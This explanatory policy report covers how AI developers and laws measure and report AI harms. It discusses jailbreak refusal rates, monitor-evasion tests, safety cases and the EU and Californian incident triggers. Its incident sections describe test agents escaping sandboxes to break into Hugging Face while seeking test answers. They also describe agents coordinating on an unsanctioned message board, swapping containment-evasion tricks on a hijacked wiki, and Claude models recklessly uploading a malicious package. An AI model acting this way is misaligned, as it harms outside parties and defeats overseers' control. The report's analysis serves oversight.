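OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The framework required the company to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but again does not define "sufficiently" with a number.

OpenAI published some measurements that informed this judgement. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

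Attackers can try repeatedly, so more than 8.5% of them could succeed even if the refusal rate is 91.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The real figure could be lower, because other systems also screen requests and OpenAI can restrict suspicious accounts, or higher, because attackers learn from each refusal. To estimate the risk from either the refusal rate or the attackers' success rate, OpenAI would also need to estimate how many people will try and what damage they could do. It limited the remaining risk by initially giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

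The essay *GPT-6 Astra*, on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity but considers several claims about its good behaviour unjustified. One is that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning from a monitor. OpenAI based this claim on an experiment in which Astra had to solve mathematics problems in secret while programming, and a monitor always noticed. The result is good evidence about those problems and that monitor, but it doesn't rule out that Astra could hide its reasoning in other ways. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

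### Smaller harms

Most harms in incident databases, such as a chatbot encouraging one person's eating disorder, are far too small to meet thresholds like hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI tests for such harms with difficult conversations based on real use and measures how often the model responds safely. As with its earlier figures on suicide and self-harm, it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It reports that Astra did at least as well as Sol in all of these tests. This comparison shows that the new model is probably no worse than the old one, but it doesn't show that the old one was safe enough.

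OpenAI sets stricter limits for users it believes to be under 18, covering topics such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot. A reply that is acceptable for an adult can therefore count as a failure if given to a teenager.

Anthropic published a more general method in *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* (2025). It distinguishes physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, and impacts on people's autonomy. For each kind, staff consider how likely and how large the harm is, whom it affects and how long it lasts. They also ask whether the AI causes the harm, how much the technology contributes to it and how feasible it is to prevent. If Claude operates banking software, for instance, the main worry is economic harm through fraud. Anthropic might then forbid certain uses, test the model for them, watch for suspicious patterns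 or block accounts.

The list resembles the tracker's types of harm but has no levels or weights. That suits a company that has to discuss very different products, but it also means two teams could follow the method carefully and reach opposite decisions.

Usage policies turn such judgements into rules for customers. Under Anthropic's policy as revised in September 2025, a business that uses Claude to help decide on loans must have a qualified professional review the decision and must disclose that it uses AI. The freelancer with the irregular income would benefit if the reviewer knew the system's weakness. But the English-test scandal shows that reviewers may simply approve the software's output.

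Safeguards against small harms can also do damage, so developers measure that too. OpenAI tests whether Astra refuses harmless requests, and warns that its monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. A company may accept many such interruptions to reduce a risk of thousands of deaths, but for insults and bad advice, the harm prevented is much closer to the harm caused.

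### Safety cases and staged reviews

A developer using a threshold can carry on until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigating incidents of model misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than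 an aircraft's or a power station's.

Suppose a company wants to argue that a model in training won't damage anybody else's computers. The case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet | Attempts by security staff and other models to get out | A shared service that nobody tested |
| If it did, somebody would notice | The share of staged escapes that monitors detect | A model that can tell staged escapes from real chances |
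| Staff could stop it in time | Timed drills | Damage that takes only seconds |

The last column makes the exercise useful because it lets a reviewer look for the weakest claim instead of having to accept or reject one overall score. But a company can also fill in such a table with whatever evidence it has, and readers of an elegant argument may not notice that nobody has thought of the fourth claim.

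OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. For use by staff, it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely, and for release it adds protection against misuse. This order makes sense because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a review just before release would have come too late.

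According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now runs training without an internet connection and automatically stops jobs if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Under the rules that OpenAI described in August, up to half an hour could pass before an alert and another half-hour before staff had to pause the activity. For threats that don't trigger an automatic stop, detecting the threat and deciding to act may therefore take much longer than the halt itself.

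### Anthropic judges its own incidents

Developers also have to classify past events. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

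In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not blame the configuration error alone, and it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The classification affects what Anthropic has to fix. If the connection was the only cause, better network controls would be enough. If the models also continued despite warning signs, they might do so again wherever their instructions are wrong, and Anthropic would have to change how it trains them. Both causes count under CSET's test for a direct link, since either a correct configuration or a more careful model would have prevented the break-ins.

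Anthropic's verdict is more credible because it is unflattering. Its finding on concealment is harder for outsiders to assess, because they would need the complete records of the models' actions and reasoning. The assessment also omits a separate incident that British government testers reported.

### Who checks the developers

The companies choose which harms to track, where to set the thresholds and which tests to run, and they can change all three. OpenAI is rewriting its framework a few months after a model first reached the top level, and, as competition intensified, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The review of Google DeepMind's framework criticizes it for still relying on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". The people who apply the rules also work for the companies. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July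 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

An advantage of the current arrangement is that developers know their models best. They have early versions, versions trained not to refuse, and records of how people use the product. Outsiders often work with much less. The UK's AI Security Institute measured some abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as control over its written reasoning, but did not directly test whether it succeeds in doing so. The Institute had limited time and couldn't finish its tests of the model acting as an agent. In its cyber tests, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. Developers also don't always decide in their own favour. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, which led to weeks of delay and used a good deal of computing power.

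Developers' knowledge of their own models is a strong reason to involve them in measuring harms, but a weak reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Much of that knowledge comes from access to the models, which developers can share with others. Knowing how a model works also doesn't give a company special authority over how large a risk other people should bear.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment and can talk to employees. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors can notice a badly designed test, but OpenAI still decides what to do about it.

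On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made a wider commitment to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

How much the auditors can achieve will depend on those standards. An audit of internal controls could establish whether OpenAI ran the tests it promised, reported every result and paused activity when an alert required it. It would not necessarily cover whether 0.600 was the right threshold for a biology test, or whether a framework should track manipulation as well as weapons. The auditors' competence is also an open question. OpenAI has backed a Californian bill on standards for AI auditors and another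 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments.

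## How laws define reportable harm

Reporting laws are binding, unlike the companies' promises to the White House. If an event meets the legal definition, the company must report it to an authority within a set time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

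Every reporting law needs a trigger, the condition that makes a report due. If the trigger is too narrow, the result may be not just a misleading count, as with a database, but authorities who don't learn of a danger in time to act.

### The EU's "serious incident"

Under the EU's AI Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, a serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that causes one of the following, whether directly or indirectly:

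- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's list of harms resembles the OECD's, but the word "serious" sets a higher threshold. Both definitions exclude near misses. Article 73 of the Act gives a provider 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. The infrastructure deadline is the shortest, probably because other authorities may still be able to limit the damage.

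The European Commission published draft guidance on these terms in September 2025. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists some of the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction, including misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and downtime. However, A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that an infringement of fundamental rights is reportable under the draft only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. One example of a reportable infringement is credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions.

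Wrongly refusing one freelancer would therefore not count, but a bank that rejected thousands of applicants because of their names would have to report doing so.

According to the consultancy RSM, the consultation on the draft closed on 7 November 2025, and companies were still waiting for a final version at that point. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted one, so these readings are provisional.

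### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review reports that the starting date for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028.

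The amended *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its reporting duty seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that identify those systems don't apply yet. So if a bank's scoring system discriminates against thousands of people in 2026, the bank probably doesn't have to report the discrimination under Article 73.

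Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. The delay also hinders efforts to measure harm, because for another 16 months authorities will lack the reports that could have shown whether the definition works.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Omnibus also added to the Act a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

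### Duties on general-purpose models

The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Article 55 of the Act covers models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The deadline is only "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

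The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show how they comply with the Act, is more exact. It sets reporting deadlines of 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

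The Code also refers to near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that a company must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. But it has to report only serious incidents. A developer can therefore follow the Code without telling the regulator about a near miss, even if it learned a great deal from it.

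### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, covers frontier models and requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the four types:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
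- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The developer has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

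The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But even one injury is reportable if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, originally set its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Its final version adopts California's definition instead, according to Sidhu and colleagues. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. The three states' counts should therefore be easier to compare than those of the public databases.

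The table applies the European and Californian definitions to some invented events, assuming that each involves a model or system that the law covers.

| Event | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's encouragement leads to one user's suicide | Yes, as a death | No, unless the developer had lost control of the model |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody gets hurt | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach under the Code | No |
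| A criminal uses a model in an attack that causes $500 million in damage | Probably, as serious harm to property | No, because the damage is below $1 billion |
| A model deceives its developer in normal use, which shows a much greater risk of catastrophe | Probably not until it causes harm | Yes |
| A credit-scoring system rejects thousands of people because of their names | Yes under the draft guidance, once the high-risk rules apply | No |

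The European definition covers far more of the ordinary harms, but California's covers one dangerous event that the European one probably doesn't. A company that operates in both places has to apply both definitions.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Nobody can yet judge these triggers by their record, because the laws are so new. Gomez and colleagues tried a different approach. They designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, applied it to ten cases, and compared its design with the AI Act and SB 53. The procedure has eight criteria:

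| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| 2 | Do existing rules exclude the field, as they may for military uses? |
| 3 | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that all should be assessed together? |
| 5 | What kind of harm occurred, and was it "severe" or "catastrophic" (level 4 or 5)? |
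| 6 | Does containing it require several countries? |
| 7 | Did it cause permanent damage that affects other countries? |
| 8 | If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that others share? |

An incident that meets the third criterion is escalated immediately, even if no one has been harmed. Other incidents are usually escalated only if they cause severe harm across borders. Less serious incidents can lead to an alert, and the rest are discarded.

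Five of the ten incidents led to escalation: a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the mass production of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two others led to an alert. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work.

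The procedure discarded the other three, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The third criterion is meant to cover such dangers before anyone dies, but it was never applied to this case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Discarding the case may have been right, since the accused already knew some toxicology. Still, waiting for proof that AI played a part can delay the use of a rule designed to apply before harm occurs.

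The exercise is useful for finding gaps, but it doesn't show how often a trigger would fail. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They had no independent list of correct answers.

### Why triggers miss harm

Gomez and colleagues use a comparison with existing laws to identify four features that cause laws to miss harm.

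Most of the reporting triggers in the AI Act and SB 53 require harm to have occurred, but a developer may see that a model has helped someone with a biological weapon without ever learning what that person did next. Public health offers a better precedent, since the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. These conditions are sensible because they would exclude most routine errors.

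SB 53's threshold for catastrophe applies to a single incident. If a chatbot's advice led to one death in each of 60 unrelated conversations, no single conversation would pass the threshold of 50. The EU's rules for the financial sector, known as DORA, instead require firms to add together computer failures with the same root cause.

Some legal definitions of harm are hard to test. To apply the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, a developer has to find all the relevant legal duties, decide what would infringe each one, and work out how an infringement would show up in its own data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are much easier to apply, but they can leave out real harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. DORA's thresholds are also measurable, but they are lower than SB 53's. They include an effect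 on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of over 24 hours, and losses of more than €100,000.

Some continuing harms are hard to treat as events because there is no particular day on which a reporting deadline could start. With Grok's images, the difficulty is adding up separate events, while psychological harm from chatbots involves hardly any separate events to add.

### When single images score low

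Thousands of people, acting independently, used Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, including images of minors. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that one such image might score 2 or 3 on the five-level severity scale. Escalation for severity starts at level 4, so a reviewer assessing the images separately could see a million of them without escalating any. Their fourth criterion solves this by counting the images as one case, because the same feature of the same product made them all possible.

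The paper is inconsistent about how severe the harm is. In one passage, the combined harm reaches level 4 or 5. In another, neither this case nor the one on psychological harm reaches level 4 for any single type of harm. Both score 3 for several types, but the procedure has no rule for combining scores. By the second account, the images did not qualify for escalation on severity. The researchers seem to have escalated them anyway because they judged the harm to be obviously severe.

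That judgement is easy to agree with, but it requires a severity scale that rises with the number of victims, as well as grouping the images. If the scale put the humiliation of one person at level 2, of a thousand people at level 3 and of a hundred thousand at level 4 (invented figures), the combined case could reach level 4 because of its number of victims. MIT has added categories for psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children to its tracker, which may help because the older categories hardly covered what these victims suffered.

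Grouping also needs limits, because if "made with AI" counted as a root cause, any minor harm could qualify as severe once enough people had suffered it. Gomez and colleagues therefore require a more specific technical or contextual cause and a time window, though people can still disagree about how long the window should be.

The EU's new ban on systems that generate such images avoids the counting problem because it applies regardless of how many people a system has humiliated. A ban suits something society wants to stop altogether, but it wouldn't work for chatbots that sometimes respond badly to people in distress, because those chatbots also help people.

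### Alarms for a change in the rate

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for a continuing harm, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, that is spread over many people and has no single event marking its start or end. A standing condition isn't a hazard, because the harm is already happening.

Chatbots distress some users in many countries every day, so the conditions for an ordinary escalation trigger are always met. The alarm would either sound constantly, and people would learn to ignore it, or never sound because meeting those conditions isn't considered enough. Gomez and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the rate, severity or distribution of the harm changes abnormally.

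The idea comes from finance. Payment firms expect some fraud, so they compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. The international banking rules in Basel II sorted operational losses into agreed categories, which made it possible to compare banks.

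Suppose a chatbot company examines a random sample of 100,000 conversations each week, and on average 80 of them show a particular harm. The count will vary by chance but rarely exceed 107, so the company could set its alarm there. If the harm became 50% more common, the expected count would rise to 120 and the alarm would go off in most weeks. With a sample of only 2,000 conversations, the same increase would raise the expected count from 1.6 to 2.4, and nobody could tell that change from chance.

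Gomez and colleagues argue that common categories must come first, then continuous measurement, and only then a level at which companies must report. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures lack common categories. Public databases also contain too few incidents to provide a baseline, so if regulators required such reports now, each company would decide for itself what level is normal.

An alarm that responds only to changes also has weaknesses of its own:

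- It accepts the starting level. A company whose chatbot was harmful from the first day would have a high baseline and no alarm.
- It can miss slow growth. If the harm becomes 2% more common every week, it nearly triples in a year, but an alarm that compares each week with the previous month may never sound.
- It ignores growth in use, so the number of people harmed can triple while the rate stays the same.
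- It can respond to a change in measurement, such as a new program for detecting the harm.

Precedents from finance suggest a partial remedy. A regulator could use a baseline that moves with recent experience, a fixed limit like the Bank of England's tolerance, and a limit on the total number of people harmed. Separate baselines for teenagers and other vulnerable groups would also help. Somebody would still have to decide how much harm is intolerable, which can't be determined from past data.

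### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an incident that nobody had planned for tested the existing reporting triggers. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and put the models in an environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face.

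Arnold and Llerena write that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR's later *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Either way, an outside company suffered real damage during an internal test.

It is doubtful that California's law required OpenAI to report this. Nobody was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which leaves only the category for deception. Arnold and Llerena go through its three conditions:

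| Condition | Does the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Perhaps. The agents got around restrictions, but early reports didn't show whether they tried to hide it |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke it | Arguably. OpenAI was testing for hacking, but not for an attack on a real company |
| It showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | The hardest to establish, since the damage was limited and most gains in ability raise the risk somewhat |

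METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. This strengthens the case for deception, though it doesn't settle the third condition. A company has to know whether the agents were deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it knows whether to report. Arnold and Llerena object that this information should come from reports. They are right, especially because a report requires little more than a date and a short summary.

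European law is more likely to cover the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems the closest fit. According to the paper, OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the disclosure was a formal report under Article 55.

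The main objection is that the duties in Article 55 may not apply to the models involved. Those duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers also think the Act's exemption for research covers testing.

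The wording partly supports this objection, but the result would be odd, because Hugging Face's losses are the same whether or not OpenAI's customers can use the model that caused them. Unreleased models are often more capable than public ones, and developers may run them with fewer safeguards. A law that applies only after release therefore misses some of the most informative incidents. Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to cover unreleased models, and the break-in is a strong reason to do so.

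### A report on a different incident

The Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. The report was about DSEwiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. It did not concern Hugging Face.

Thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over the site in the spring and left about 18,000 messages. The agents exchanged answers to test questions and tricks for getting past the barriers meant to contain them, according to *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story carried by Deccan Chronicle. Outside researchers published the discovery on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day, after weeks of silence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, says the silence renewed doubts about the company's transparency.

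On the Act's wording alone, Hennis seems right to doubt that OpenAI had to make this report. Hennis compares the takeover with the Act's definition and finds no death, no disrupted infrastructure and no obvious breach of fundamental rights. Filling a disused wiki with messages is a kind of property damage, but hardly a serious one.

OpenAI still had good reasons to file the report. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so OpenAI conceded little by filing. It had also just said that the industry needed standards for disclosing such events. And the takeover was an important warning, because agents that were supposed to be contained had found a way to coordinate. That mattered more than the damage, but the definition of a serious incident would exclude the takeover because the damage was small.

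OpenAI did not file a formal report on another event, the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI broke a rule in the RubyGems case or did more than the law required in the wiki case.

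The Commission wouldn't say when the report on the wiki arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks before the company spoke publicly. It adds that outside researchers discovered the takeover, which the monitoring in place had missed. A deadline of 5 or 15 days is of little use for an incident that the company hasn't noticed, and automated monitoring misses many ordinary faults too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

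### Questions from the Commission and a lawsuit

The AI Office can request information from providers without waiting for reports. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

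Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in a speech that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies.

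The Commission asked both companies for more details in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The duty to report incidents had evidently not given the Commission complete information, since it had to ask how many there were.

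These requests show that a regulator with the power to ask questions can partly make up for a narrow reporting trigger, provided it already knows that something has happened. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in and announced it, but a regulator might never have asked about a less noticeable incident. The requests don't establish that either company broke the law.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Whether OpenAI took enough care is a separate question from whether it had to report the attack to the state. A lawsuit can reveal far more detail than a short report, but it comes months after the event and usually only if the event is already public.

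### Precise and broad triggers

With a precise trigger, a company can tell whether it has to report an incident, and a regulator can prove that the company failed to do so. California's $1 billion threshold is clearer than "serious harm to property". But when the harm is that large, the authorities will rarely learn anything from the report that they haven't already seen on the news.

A broad reporting requirement can cover events that legislators did not foresee, such as AI agents taking over a wiki. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, which might include unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures. But companies would have to judge what others would find informative, so a cautious company might report every odd result while a less cautious one might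 decide that nothing was surprising.

The amount of work a broad trigger creates, which is the usual objection to it, depends on what each report requires. Suppose developers have 1,000 unexpected events a year, and a full report takes 40 hours to write. Reporting every event in full would take 40,000 hours, the work of about 20 people full-time. If developers instead file a one-hour notice for each event and the authority asks for full reports on only 50, the total falls to 3,000 hours, the work of fewer than two people. A narrow trigger that covered only two events would take 80 hours, but the authority would receive no report of the other 998.

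These figures are invented, but they support Arnold and Llerena's proposal to require brief notices in many cases and detailed reports in fewer. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies report many incidents periodically, so that staff can deal with the problem first. To avoid punishing companies that look for problems, laws could allow them to combine reports and leave out names. Laws could also set minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that must report only what its assessments find can avoid reporting by assessing less.

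The case for broad reporting is strongest for the few companies that build the most capable models. Gomez and colleagues point out that these companies can often see dangers that nobody else can, but have the least incentive to report them. The companies also have the staff and records to write a short notice. For a county that uses a benefits tool, the same reporting duty could take caseworkers away from correcting wrongful refusals. A yearly count of corrected decisions might be more useful there than a large number of notices.

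Arnold and Llerena warn that a company's report is wasted if it stays in a state agency that has little authority and can't pass it on, and some state laws restrict such sharing. Federal officials would often be better placed to act on a security threat, and European and American authorities may each hold reports that the other needs. The AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with authorities elsewhere, but only after signing confidentiality agreements with them.
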